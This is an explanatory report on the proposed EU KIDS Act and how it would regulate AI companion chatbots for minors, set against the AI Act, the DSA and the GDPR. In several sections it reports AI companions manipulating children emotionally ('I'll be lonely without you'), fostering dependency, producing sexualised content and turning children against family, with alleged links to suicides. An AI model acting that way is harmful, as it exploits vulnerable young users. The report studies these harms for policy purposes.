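# AI companions in the proposed EU KIDS Act

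## What is the EU KIDS Act, and how far has it got?

The EU KIDS Act is a proposed European Union regulation on the protection of minors online. The European Commission, the EU's executive, put it forward on 17 September 2026 as COM(2026) 681. The name is short for "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". The proposal defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the age of majority in a particular country. As of early December 2026 it was not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states), which enact EU legislation, had not adopted it.

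On 13 July 2026, a panel of experts advising Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for limits across the EU on social media use by children under 13, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. The panel's 156-page report also set out a much broader programme of rules on how services are built. Von der Leyen previewed the KIDS Act in her State of the Union address on 16 September, and the Commission presented it the next day, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The Commission wrote a separate law instead of amending its existing digital laws. Nobody outside the Commission knew what legal form the Act would take until the very end, notes Galissaire (2026) in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*.

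Most news coverage focused on the age, 15, from which children could open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. Dreyer argues in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a legal overview from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, that this age limit is a very small part of the text. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the web page where it published the text, gives the aim as protecting minors from "risky digital services and AI systems", but its main paragraph is also about social media accounts, with almost nothing on chatbots.

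### What the proposal covers

The duties would fall on providers, meaning companies that offer social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions or general conversational chatbots (assistants such as ChatGPT). Dreyer counts seven categories because he separates gaming platforms from games, and he adds that a few duties would apply to companies that run operating systems. The rules would apply to any provider whose service is available to users in the EU, wherever the provider is based. This matters for AI companions because two of the best-known, Character.AI and Replika, come from American companies.

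The proposal exempts non-profit encyclopedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and government services. It also leaves out messaging apps, because the Commission took its definition of a social network from the Digital Markets Act, an earlier law that treats messaging as a separate type of service. Dreyer finds this gap remarkable, given how much of the risk of unwanted contact arises in messaging. The Commission had no existing definitions of AI companions and general chatbots to borrow, so it wrote new ones.

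Accounts from launch day differ on which services the design requirements cover, which matters for small companies. LaCasse ties the requirements to "very large online platforms", a legal class for services with a huge European audience. Dreyer and Galissaire, who both go through the proposal's articles, describe duties that depend on the type of service. Their reading is the safer one. LaCasse's would exclude most companion apps, which have far smaller audiences than Instagram or TikTok.

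The text has more than forty articles. Chapter II deals with children's access to social networks and video-sharing platforms, by age tier. Chapter III, the longest, covers safety by design, which requires providers to build protection into a product's features and default settings rather than only removing harmful material afterwards. Galissaire gives the example of Article 9, which would rule out social media designs that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay or rewards that users lose by staying away. In the same chapter, Article 14 sets the corresponding duties for AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Chapter V covers age assurance, meaning any method of establishing how old a user is. Article 34 divides up supervision and assigns AI companions to the authorities that already enforce the EU's AI law.

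### What an AI companion is

In everyday use, an AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company. The user picks or invents a character with a name and a manner of speaking, and the conversation may go on for weeks. The character often draws on what the user told it earlier. In *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, Olunrewaju describes chatbots for personal interaction by their "emotionally responsive conversations" and identifies three kinds: chatbots inside social and communication platforms, general-purpose chatbots, and chatbots on platforms made for social interaction.

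General assistants are hard for legislators to classify because a teenager can use the same app for algebra and for comfort. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), a submission from an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes conversational AI as part of children's everyday lives for information, schoolwork and, increasingly, companionship. "Companion" can therefore describe a product or a way of using one, and the proposal's legal definition has to set a boundary between the two.

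A social media feed shows a child things that other people made, in an order chosen by a recommender system (software that predicts what will hold the user's attention). Trouble comes from the material, from strangers, or from a design that keeps the child scrolling. A conversation with an AI companion, by contrast, usually involves no other person. The software writes each reply for one user, in response to what that user just typed, and no bystander is there to report it. The conversation itself can also make the child want to stay, even without an endless scroll.

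Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) records a hypothetical example that Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak member of the European Parliament, gave at a seminar on 10 November 2026. A child tries to end a chat, and the chatbot answers, "I'll be lonely without you". A filter for violence or sexual content would let this reply pass, and its effect depends on how attached the child already is. Cifrová Ostrihoňová concluded that companies need to test how their chatbots behave after weeks of conversation, which is very different from checking replies one at a time.

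### The legal setting

An EU regulation binds companies directly and in the same way in every member state. A directive sets requirements that each country then writes into national law, with some room for variation. Choosing a regulation is a real change in this field. Dreyer explains that protecting young people from harmful media was long left to the member states because it meant judging content, which falls under culture, an area where the EU has little power to legislate. The EU regulated the subject mainly through directives that set minimum standards.

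The Commission's solution was to leave content almost entirely alone and regulate how services work: their recommender systems, default settings, contact functions, notifications and rewards. An authority can assess an autoplay button without judging the video that plays next. This lets the Commission base the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. Dreyer's account is persuasive for social media, but design and content look harder to separate in AI companions. A companion's design is largely what it will say and how it says it, so a message such as "I'll be lonely without you" is both a design choice and a piece of content.

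A regulation's binding rules are in its articles. The age of 15, for instance, is in Article 6(1). The recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles that give the reasons for the law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself, so a warning about AI companions that appeared only in a recital would not require companies to do anything.

Discussion of the proposal often refers to two existing laws. The first is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. Its Article 28 already requires platforms that minors can use, except those run by small firms, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services pose to minors, and the Commission supervises their compliance.

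Article 28 is short and vague. In July 2025 the Commission published more than sixty pages of non-binding guidelines on how to comply with it. According to Galissaire, the KIDS Act is new mainly because it would make some of that guidance binding and would extend safety by design beyond the platforms the DSA was written for, to games and chatbots. The extension is the change that matters for companions, because the DSA was designed around services that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with software fits that model poorly.

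The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and models. It bans some practices and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. National authorities enforce it together with the AI Office, a department of the Commission. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Under these duties, chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.

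That may not help a child much. Cifrová Ostrihoňová also said at the seminar that a child can know the other party is a chatbot and still feel that they owe it time or affection. The AI Act contains provisions on children, but Dreyer calls them rather "invisible" in the text. The Future of Life Institute goes further, arguing that existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful replies to a child in crisis. The institute has an interest in saying so, but the Commission evidently saw a gap too, since it wrote separate rules for AI companions.

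### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The proposal rests on Article 114, so it follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and Council have equal power. It cannot become law without the support of Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). In Parliament, a committee takes the lead, and its rapporteur drafts amendments and later negotiates on Parliament's behalf. In the Council, national officials work through the text before ministers agree on a common position, which needs the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from both sides then meet with the Commission, usually in private, to agree on a text that Parliament and Council can each approve. The first round has no deadline, and either side can rewrite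 Article 14 or try to remove it.

The first step was a public consultation. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, dated 2 October, invited comments from children, parents, teachers and platforms until 26 November 2026. The Commission promised to summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council. The comments do not themselves change the proposal, but legislators can use them to draft amendments. For example, the Future of Life Institute's submission, published on 7 December, makes five recommendations centred on Article 14 and the provisions that determine its scope.

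Parliament has begun to assign work on the proposal. On 17 November the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, chose Dóra Dávid of Hungary's Tisza party as rapporteur. Ancsy (2026), in *Dávid Dóra lesz az EU KIDS Act jogszabálycsomag egyik EP-jelentéstevője*, reported this from the Hungarian news agency MTI, which cited Tisza's delegation. Under a deal between the political groups, there would be a second rapporteur from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats. Urfi (2026), in *Tiszás képviselő lehet az online gyerekvédelem uniós jelentéstevője*, wrote the same morning that Dávid "may" get the role. That caution seems right, since the committee still has to formally appoint her.

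As Ancsy relays the announcement, Tisza did not name the Socialist rapporteur or the lead committee, or say whether the two rapporteurs would sit on one committee or on two that share the file. The choice matters because a committee used to consumer law and one used to civil liberties could take quite different views of how much a provider should know about a child's age or conversations. Dávid wants to move fast. She called for a law that keeps pace with technology and gives the authorities effective tools.

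The Council's progress is harder to follow because its preparatory meetings are private. No agreed position of the member states appears to have become public by early December. Age limits may well take up much of the ministers' time. Smalley lists France and Spain among the countries that have introduced or plan their own social media bans, and the Commission wants one age limit for the whole EU instead of differing national rules. Governments have less national law on AI companions to defend, so Article 14 could be easier to agree on, or it could just get less attention.

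The start date is not settled either. An EU law enters into force shortly after publication, but regulators can enforce its duties only from the date of application, a distinction Data Protection Report draws for the AI Act. Under the KIDS Act, according to Dreyer, social networks and video-sharing platforms would have six months from the date of application to find out whether their existing account holders are under 15. That date depends on when Parliament and Council finish work on the law and how much preparation time they grant.

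The EU can postpone a law's rules even after agreeing on when they will apply. In 2026 it revised the AI Act and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* describes this as part of a simplification effort. The act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to a Commission official in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

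## What does it show that the text names AI companions about seventy times?

The claim that the proposal's text names AI companions about seventy times began to circulate along with the proposal in September 2026. Commentary paired it with the observation that the Commission treats AI companions as a category separate from social media. The figure has no identifiable author, so nobody can say what was counted or what point the number was meant to support. It may well be right, but it has not been checked here against the proposal's text and is best treated as rough and unverified.

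It is also uncertain which version of the text the count comes from, because two were available that week and either could be searched. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern*, published the Commission's draft on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org on the afternoon of 16 September. The official proposal followed a day later.

The difference between versions could matter a good deal. Two days before the official presentation, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would restrict social media, chatbots and online games for under-15s, with exceptions for supervised use. It also warned that the draft could still change. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, writes that the Commission proposed a clear minimum age for social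 media but took a "notably different" approach to AI chatbots and companions. Either the text changed in the last few days or the early press reports had simplified it. A word count could not settle which, because a clause barring children from AI companions and a clause allowing them access under conditions can each contain the phrase once.

### What would one count?

A Commission proposal contains several texts in one file. It opens with an explanatory memorandum, in which the Commission sets out its reasons, the legal basis and the results of its consultations. The memorandum is not part of the law, and the final text adopted by Parliament and Council omits it. The recitals, the articles and any annexes follow the memorandum. A proposal that costs the EU money normally also has a financial statement that estimates budget and staff.

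The figure of about seventy comes without a breakdown by section, so it doesn't show how much of the binding law concerns AI companions. They would appear throughout the binding rules if sixty of the mentions were in the articles, but if sixty were in the memorandum and recitals, the Commission would have explained its worries at length and legislated briefly. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) also cites a separate Commission staff working document alongside the proposal, and a search of both documents would return a higher number.

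The total also depends on how mentions are counted. A search for "AI companion" finds the plural, and it includes headings and footnotes unless someone removes them by hand. In a PDF, it can miss a phrase that breaks across two lines. It will miss "these systems" or "such services", even when the sentence is plainly about AI companions. The total can vary by language too, because the EU publishes its proposals in all its official languages and a translator may handle a term differently. Dreyer, writing in German, lists the services with design duties and uses one word, "KI-Chatbots", where the English text has two categories. This shorthand does no harm in an overview, but a search based on it would give a different total.

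The count of about seventy is also hard to interpret without other counts to compare it with. The two obvious comparisons are "general conversational chatbot" and "social networking", counted in the same version, under the same rule and in the same parts of the file. Neither count seems to be available. If "general conversational chatbot" also appeared about seventy times, that would suggest the drafters usually name the two products together, and the figure would not show any special attention to AI companions. AI companions would look like a secondary subject if "social networking" appeared several hundred times, but surprisingly central if it appeared fifty times.

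The figure of about seventy is somewhat less impressive when averaged over the text. Even if every mention were in the forty-odd articles, there would be fewer than two per article. The mentions probably cluster in the definitions and in Article 14 rather than being spread evenly.

### Why repetition adds no duties

Legal drafters repeat terms on purpose. If a drafter replaced "AI companion" with "virtual friend" for variety, as a journalist might, a company's lawyers could argue that a virtual friend is something else, to which the rule does not apply. Drafters therefore use the full phrase wherever a rule applies, and when a rule covers two products, they name both every time.

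An invented example shows how much an umbrella term can change the count. A law contains five duties for AI companions and general conversational chatbots, five recitals that each explain one duty, and one exemption for small companies. Draft A defines "conversational service" once as covering both products and uses that term from then on. Draft B has no umbrella term and repeats "AI companions and general conversational chatbots" each time. The table shows how many times "AI companion" occurs in each draft.

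| Place in the invented law | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "AI companion" | 1 | 1 |
| Definition of "conversational service" | 1 | 0 |
| Heading of the article on duties | 0 | 1 |
| Five duties | 0 | 5 |
| Five recitals | 0 | 5 |
| One exemption | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 13 |

The two drafts would place the same requirements on the same companies, but Draft B mentions AI companions more than six times as often. "General conversational chatbot" would also appear thirteen times in Draft B, so the count gives no reason to think that the drafter cared more about one product than the other. If legislators added two more exemptions to Draft B, worded like the first, the count would rise to fifteen even though the law would be weaker.

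The real proposal contains provisions of all these kinds. Roeingh explains that Recital 32 gives the reasons for the limits Article 14(1)(b) would put on conversational memory, a system's use of a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. If both passages name AI companions, a single duty accounts for at least two mentions. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the duty to keep monitoring risks after launch, and that exemption may have to name AI companions too. The proposal would also prevent AI companions embedded in social networks, video-sharing platforms or games from switching on automatically or appearing prominently. A sentence like that would add one mention each to the counts for AI companions and social networks, so it is poor evidence that the two are separate.

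A count of mentions can also understate a law's reach, because a law can cover a product without naming it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in May that the EU had no legal framework focused on AI companions, but that they might still fall within the scope of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act bans certain manipulative and exploitative practices whatever the product is called. Roeingh fairly adds that its drafters did not have people's relationships with conversational AI in mind, so it covers these products only indirectly. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and Galissaire reports that observers expect it to deal with many of the design practices that the KIDS Act is meant to curb. If adopted, that law could cover AI companions that use those practices, even without naming them.

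The absence of a word also needs careful interpretation. Roeingh sees a potential gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly address model training, although a chatbot's agreeable and empathic manner can come from how its developer trained it. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Article 14 covers "system behaviors" as well as design features. A provider whose chatbot behaves in a prohibited way would presumably be responsible whether the cause was the training data or the app's settings. The gap would be real for a developer that trains a model and leaves the companion product to someone else. Identifying that gap requires checking who counts as the provider under the proposal, which a search for the word "training" would not show.

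The age limit of 15 is perhaps the best argument against judging what matters in a law by counting words. The Commission's own press release focused on it, Dreyer notes, yet it is set out in a single paragraph, which could change the daily routine of millions of children.

### What the figure is good for

The count is still reasonable evidence of how much attention the text gives AI companions, and researchers who study political texts count words for this purpose. In May the EU had no framework focused on AI companions. Four months later the Commission published a text that, if the figure is anywhere near right, mentions them repeatedly. If a drafter had added them at the last minute to a law about Instagram, the text would probably have mentioned them only a few times. Zero mentions would have been even more informative, because any protection would then have come from general rules.

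Although the draft names AI companions often, not all of its readers focused on them. Meineck opens his article on the draft with age checks for social media, video platforms, apps and games, and with the proof of custody that adults would need to set up an account for a child. He does not mention AI companions in that summary. He was writing for readers who worry about surveillance, and for them the age checks were the news. The commentator who counted about seventy mentions presumably had a different interest in the text.

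The count could become more useful as the proposal moves through Parliament and Council. If someone published the counting method and applied it to each new version, readers could use a sudden drop to decide where to look for changes. They would still have to read the text, because Parliament's negotiators might have cut a duty or might only have introduced an umbrella term, as in Draft A, without changing the substance.

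### Better signs of a separate category

Whether the law treats AI companions as a category of their own depends on the category's legal consequences. One way to test this is to imagine that legislators deleted the category and classed its products as social networks. If companies, children and regulators would then face different rules, the category has a legal effect. Four features of a law make that likely: a separate definition of the product, specific duties for its providers, a separate rule on children's access, and a particular authority to supervise it.

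The proposal distinguishes AI companions from social media in four ways. It defines them separately. Article 14 sets design duties for them, while other articles cover the feeds and rewards of social networks. The minimum age for social media accounts does not automatically apply to them. Article 34 would make the authorities that enforce the AI Act responsible for supervising them. The commentary was therefore right that AI companions are a separate category, whatever the count of about seventy mentions shows.

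The text could have named AI companions seventy times without giving them a single rule of their own. In July 2026, *Broad range of digital services to face EU under-13 access curbs* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the expert panel advising von der Leyen had used the concept of "social media plus", which looked beyond social media platforms to other services, possibly including AI companions, app stores, video games and video-sharing sites. A law built on that concept might have applied the same rules to every service on a single list, and its drafters might have written out the whole list in each provision.

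The proposal separates AI companions clearly from social media, but much less clearly from assistants such as ChatGPT. It defines AI companions and general conversational chatbots separately, but Roeingh concludes that the split has "little legal significance" because the same Article 14 duties apply to both. He also finds the boundaries between them hard to predict. For Article 14, that uncertainty matters little if a product clearly fits at least one definition, since the provider would have the same duties either way. It matters more for a product at the outer edge, where the provider could argue that neither definition fits. A count of "AI companion" alone doesn't show that the separation is clearer in one case than in the other.

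The four features also differ in importance, and the duties matter most. A definition has no effect until a rule uses it, and legislators could merge the two definitions of conversational AI without weakening children's protection much. If Parliament and the Council deleted only Article 14, the definition, the recitals and perhaps dozens of the seventy mentions would remain, but the rules on how providers may design AI companions would be gone.

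## Why did the Commission single out AI companions?

EU law already regulated companion apps before September 2026. The AI Act, the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, each cover part of what such an app does.

An invented user, Lena, helps to show what each law does not cover. She is 13, lives in Germany and has installed a companion app from an American company with 80 employees. She talks to one character every evening for two months. The character remembers her quarrel with a friend and tells her it has missed her. When she says she wants to go to bed, it answers that it will be lonely. It never writes anything violent or sexual.

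### The AI Act

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act could apply to Lena's app. The first covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, including that due to age. An authority acting for Lena would probably choose the second ban, since it would not have to show that the company had deceived her.

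Both bans have a high threshold. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The manipulation ban also requires the technique to appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. Lena goes to bed an hour late and sees less of her friends. That is plausibly a distortion of her behaviour, but an authority would struggle to call it significant harm after two months.

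The AI Act's requirement of significant harm can cover psychological damage, since Recital 29 mentions psychological health and includes harm that accumulates over time. A joint report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that the requirement often excludes such damage, which overstates what the text says. But the damage is hard to prove. The authority would have to show that significant harm was at least likely, and that it came from the app and not from the loneliness that made Lena install it.

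Their other complaint, that nobody can say with certainty which companion practices count as manipulative, is more convincing. For example, "I missed you" is untrue when software writes it, but it is also an ordinary line for a fictional character that the user chose.

The disclosure duty in Article 50 would change little for Lena. It requires notice no later than a person's first interaction with the system, unless it is already obvious that the system is an AI. One clear notice on the first evening would probably be enough, and Lena already knew what she was installing.

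The act's more demanding duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and exam grading, that does not include companionship. The list does include emotion recognition, but the act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An app that infers from Lena's typed messages that she is sad is therefore outside the definition. If the app analysed her tone during voice calls, it might be covered.

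EU legislators can extend Article 5, and they did so in the 2026 revision, banning AI systems that undress people in images or create child sexual abuse material, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*. The ban covers systems made for these purposes and systems without effective safeguards against them. These harms are easier to describe in a legal text than emotional dependency is.

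The revision was also meant to simplify the act. In February, Eurochild (2026), a network of children's rights groups, published a letter from more than 80 organisations and experts. They warned Parliament that the Commission's plan threatened children's privacy and the act's rules on high-risk systems and transparency. So the Commission was proposing to loosen its general AI law a few months before it proposed a stricter law for children.

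### The Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates services by category. An online platform stores information that its users supply and spreads it to the public. A search engine takes a query and searches, in principle, all websites. Lena's app does neither in its conversations with her, because the company's own model generates the text and only she reads it. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that the DSA had left such products in a "regulatory grey zone".

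The classification is unclear because a single product can do several things. Some companion apps have a public gallery of user-made characters, which looks a lot like a platform. Article 28 could then apply to the gallery but not to the conversation that starts when Lena taps on a character. An assistant that searches the web could more plausibly be classed as a search engine.

In May, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked the Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as very large search engines under the DSA, and to add "online chatbots" as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027 (CCDH, 2026). Designation could help with ChatGPT, but it would do little about Lena's app, which doesn't search anything and has a small audience.

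If the app did count as a platform, Lena would gain quite a lot of protection. With 80 employees, the company is too large for the small-firm exemption, so Article 28 would apply to it. The article also bans profiling-based advertising to minors, as Better Internet for Kids, an EU-backed online safety programme, explains. According to Galissaire, the more detailed July 2025 guidelines recommend private accounts by default for minors, recommender systems that reduce their exposure to harmful content, and switching off features that can lead to excessive use.

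Most of this advice assumes a service with profiles and a feed. When the Commission prepared the guidelines, it considered companions mainly as features that platforms were adding to their own services, where they might make existing risks worse. If Lena met the same character on Instagram, the DSA would apply to the platform and require Meta to assess the systemic risks to minors. She has much weaker protection when she has the same conversation in a separate app.

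Enforcement has had the same focus. In a formal reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) cited its proceedings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook over algorithms and addictive design, including a preliminary finding against TikTok that February. Galissaire adds a preliminary finding in April that Meta had not adequately addressed the risks of under-13s using its services, similar findings against four pornography platforms, and an open case on Snapchat. These cases are about services that spread content, and an argument about endless scrolling is of little use against a product that consists of one conversation.

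### Data protection law

The GDPR avoids the problem of categories because it applies whenever a company processes personal data. Lena's messages about her quarrel are personal data, and anything she writes about her health or sexuality is specially protected. The company needs a legal basis for using her messages. If it relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent's agreement for children under a certain age, which each country sets between 13 and 16. Germany has kept 16, so Lena's parents would have to agree. In Belgium, where the age is 13, she could consent herself.

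Regulators have used this law against a companion app. In May 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked users' ages sufficiently. The fine is good evidence that the EU already had some power to act sixteen months before the KIDS Act proposal.

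But suppose Lena's mother agrees, and the company explains clearly what it stores and why. The app may then remember the quarrel and use it to tell Lena how much it has missed her. Data protection law restricts how the company uses information about her, but it does much less to regulate the emotional effect of a reply. A character could ask her to stay up late without using any stored information.

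SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC are also sceptical about consent. People tell a companion intimate things over time, often without planning to, and a vulnerable user may find it hard to judge what to reveal. The two organisations add that companies train language models on large amounts of possibly personal data with little transparency, which makes the GDPR's standards hard to apply.

A lawyer would therefore have several things to check in Lena's case, such as the AI notice and her parents' consent. A careful company could get all of these right while barely changing the product.

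### Pressure from Parliament, researchers and families

Ten months before the proposal, the European Parliament had already asked for an age limit on AI companions. *Protection of minors online* (2025), a non-binding resolution of 26 November 2025, called for a common EU minimum age of 16 for access to social media, with parents able to authorise younger children. It asked for the same age limit for video-sharing platforms and for AI companions that present risks to minors.

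In its resolution, Parliament asked for an absolute minimum age of 13 only for social media, so "16, or 13 with parental consent" is not an accurate summary for all three services. For video services and AI companions, Parliament wanted von der Leyen's expert panel to assess whether a limit of 13 made sense. Without such a limit, a parent could have let a ten-year-old use a companion.

Elsewhere in the resolution, members asked the Commission to use its review of consumer law to consider extra safeguards and transparency standards for these products, as well as a ban on human-like features. They wanted children to be able to leave a chatbot easily and worried about chatbots nudging children to buy things. They also wrote that the risks of generative AI, including companion chatbots, had in some cases already led to tragedies, among them suicides.

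Parliament also saw a problem with how existing law is enforced. It urged member states to appoint the authorities that enforce the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, and asked those authorities to investigate whether AI systems exploit minors' vulnerabilities. It complained that enforcement of EU law remained short of resources across the member states. This is a fair objection to the case for a new act, because nobody will know how far Article 5 reaches until an authority applies it to a companion app, and the same understaffed authorities could struggle to enforce a new law too.

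The report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC gave legislators more concrete evidence. The team reviewed the law and existing research, and tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI using profiles of vulnerable users in a range of situations. They looked at design that encourages dependency, consumer problems, what the chatbots wrote and how the companies handled data.

In the tests, Replika had strong guardrails but encouraged dependency. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. My AI limited some features for young users, though the testers still had concerns about it. Such tests show what a product can do but not how often it happens, and the report does not measure psychological effects. Still, the Replika result suggests that a company can filter dangerous replies fairly well while its product encourages dependency, which is also the problem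 with Lena's app.

In May, Parliament's research service published a briefing, *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). It describes a sharp rise in use, especially among the young, and reports of children who encountered sexualised conversations or prompts to harm themselves. It argues that companions share some problems with general chatbots but raise others because users can customise them and become strongly attached to them. It also notes that very few countries had proposed laws on the subject.

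Figures on use made the issue look more immediate, though some need careful interpretation. In an American poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which the clinic and BEUC cite, nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI system. Because the question included people they knew, one such teenager could lead a whole group of friends to answer yes. Galissaire reports a survey in which 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI confided in it.

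The best-known cases came from the United States. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after falling in love with one of its characters. She called the platform experimental and said it lacked proper guardrails to keep teenagers out of sexual and suicidal conversations. More families have since sued, including one in September 2025. According to the clinic and BEUC, the complaints commonly allege sexual content involving minors, characters that turned children against family and friends, and features designed to create dependency.

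These are allegations by families, not court findings, and a lawsuit over one death cannot show how most children are affected. But they showed legislators that harm could develop over a long series of private conversations that a parent might never see. Existing EU law did little to prevent such cases unless the age checks or data handling were also at fault.

Lawsuits also offer limited protection, because compensation comes after the harm and a family may recover little if the company cannot pay.

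By spring 2026, there was a fair amount of agreement that existing EU rules were insufficient, but not on which law should address the problem. The clinic and BEUC wanted the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation without proof of physical harm, and the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features. Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, likewise found existing regulation insufficient and made three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act.

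The expert panel linked AI companions more closely to child protection. It met in March to examine the scientific evidence, in April to review existing EU law and national policies, and in June to discuss recommendations (European Commission, 2026). The panel advised against letting under-13s use social media or AI companions unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). It also wanted providers to be required to show that their services are safe for minors.

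### The Commission's own reasons

Von der Leyen mostly gave reasons that apply to the whole technology industry. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act va réinitialiser les règles du jeu*, she argued in her State of the Union address that Europe did not have to accept addictive features or AI that sexualises pictures of girls as normal. At the launch the next day, she said the big platforms had not been designed with children's well-being and development in mind. She also said that children needed clear limits to protect them from companies that make money from their attention, and that parents could not be expected to keep up with algorithms.

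All of this would justify rules for TikTok as much as for companion apps. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the more specific reason at the same launch. She said AI chatbots and assistants would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk that children become emotionally dependent on them. Euractiv put that idea in its headline, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU Kids Act targets AI chatbots that are too friendly").

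The proposal and its accompanying staff working document explain why a companion's friendliness could be a problem. Roeingh finds that the proposal is concerned with systems that simulate emotions or personal relationships in ways that create dependency. He cites the staff working document, SWD(2026) 681, for the point that the risk may become visible only across many exchanges that seem harmless. Recital 32 of the proposal adds that memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Lena's two months with her character fit this description closely, and the existing laws are weakest in cases like hers.

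The Commission also lists protecting the single market among the proposal's aims, along with keeping the rules and their enforcement coherent. The single market is a weaker reason to regulate AI companions than social media, because there is less national law to harmonise. Figueiredo and Brandstätter mentioned new Italian rules in September 2025, but Negreiro and Anaç found few countries with specific legislation. The EU can also use Article 114 to prevent future differences between national laws if they are likely to arise. Even so, with so little national law in place, concern about children explains the companion rules better than concern about trade.

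The AI Act's bans require an authority to establish that significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely. The most important legal change in the proposal is that, under Article 14, an authority would instead have to show that a system simulates a relationship in a way "likely to create emotional dependencies". It could object to the design of Lena's app without first proving that two months of use had seriously harmed her.

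Virkkunen's promise about "human friends" goes further than the proposal, at least as Roeingh reads it. The proposal would restrict design choices that can turn companionship into dependency, but would not forbid companionship itself. Lena could still have her character, but the company would have to work out how friendly the character is allowed to be.

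## Which products would count as AI companions?

Lena's app is an easy case because its maker built it for people who want to talk to a character. Many other products offer company only as a secondary function, such as an assistant that a teenager confides in after finishing an essay. Article 14 would apply only to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that are accessible to minors.

### The two definitions

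The Commission borrowed the definition of a social network from the Digital Markets Act, along with other definitions. Under that act, a social network is a platform where users connect and communicate with each other, and the Commission has already applied the definition to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok. Nobody has yet applied the two new definitions of conversational AI.

According to Roeingh, the definitions can cover general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions, so a company could not avoid them just by calling its product an assistant. The answers below about particular products are based on published descriptions of the definitions and on the aim of Article 14, so the exact legal wording could change some of them.

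In May, before the Act was proposed, the European Parliamentary Research Service described AI companions as chatbots "powered by large language models (LLMs) designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". This description is a useful starting point, though not the legal definition, because a legislator has to decide how to treat each of its elements.

The simplest element is the technology, a large language model, which composes new text in reply to whatever the user writes. A doll with forty recorded sentences would therefore not qualify. The AI Act's definition of an AI system similarly excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Future of Life Institute describes the proposal as building on the AI Act, so it is likely to make the same exclusion.

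Which products count depends most on whether "designed for" refers to the purpose the company gives its product or to what the product can do. The AI Act often relies on "intended purpose", which an authority works out from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The company has some control over all of these, so a test based on capability would be much harder to avoid. It would also cover far more products, because almost any modern assistant can play a romantic partner if asked.

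"Personalised" excludes little, since many ordinary assistants now adapt to their users. "Emotionally engaging" is even vaguer. Roeingh points out that consistently empathic, agreeable, human-like replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one. Plenty of office software produces replies like that. If the legal definition has no firm test of purpose, these two elements will do little to narrow it.

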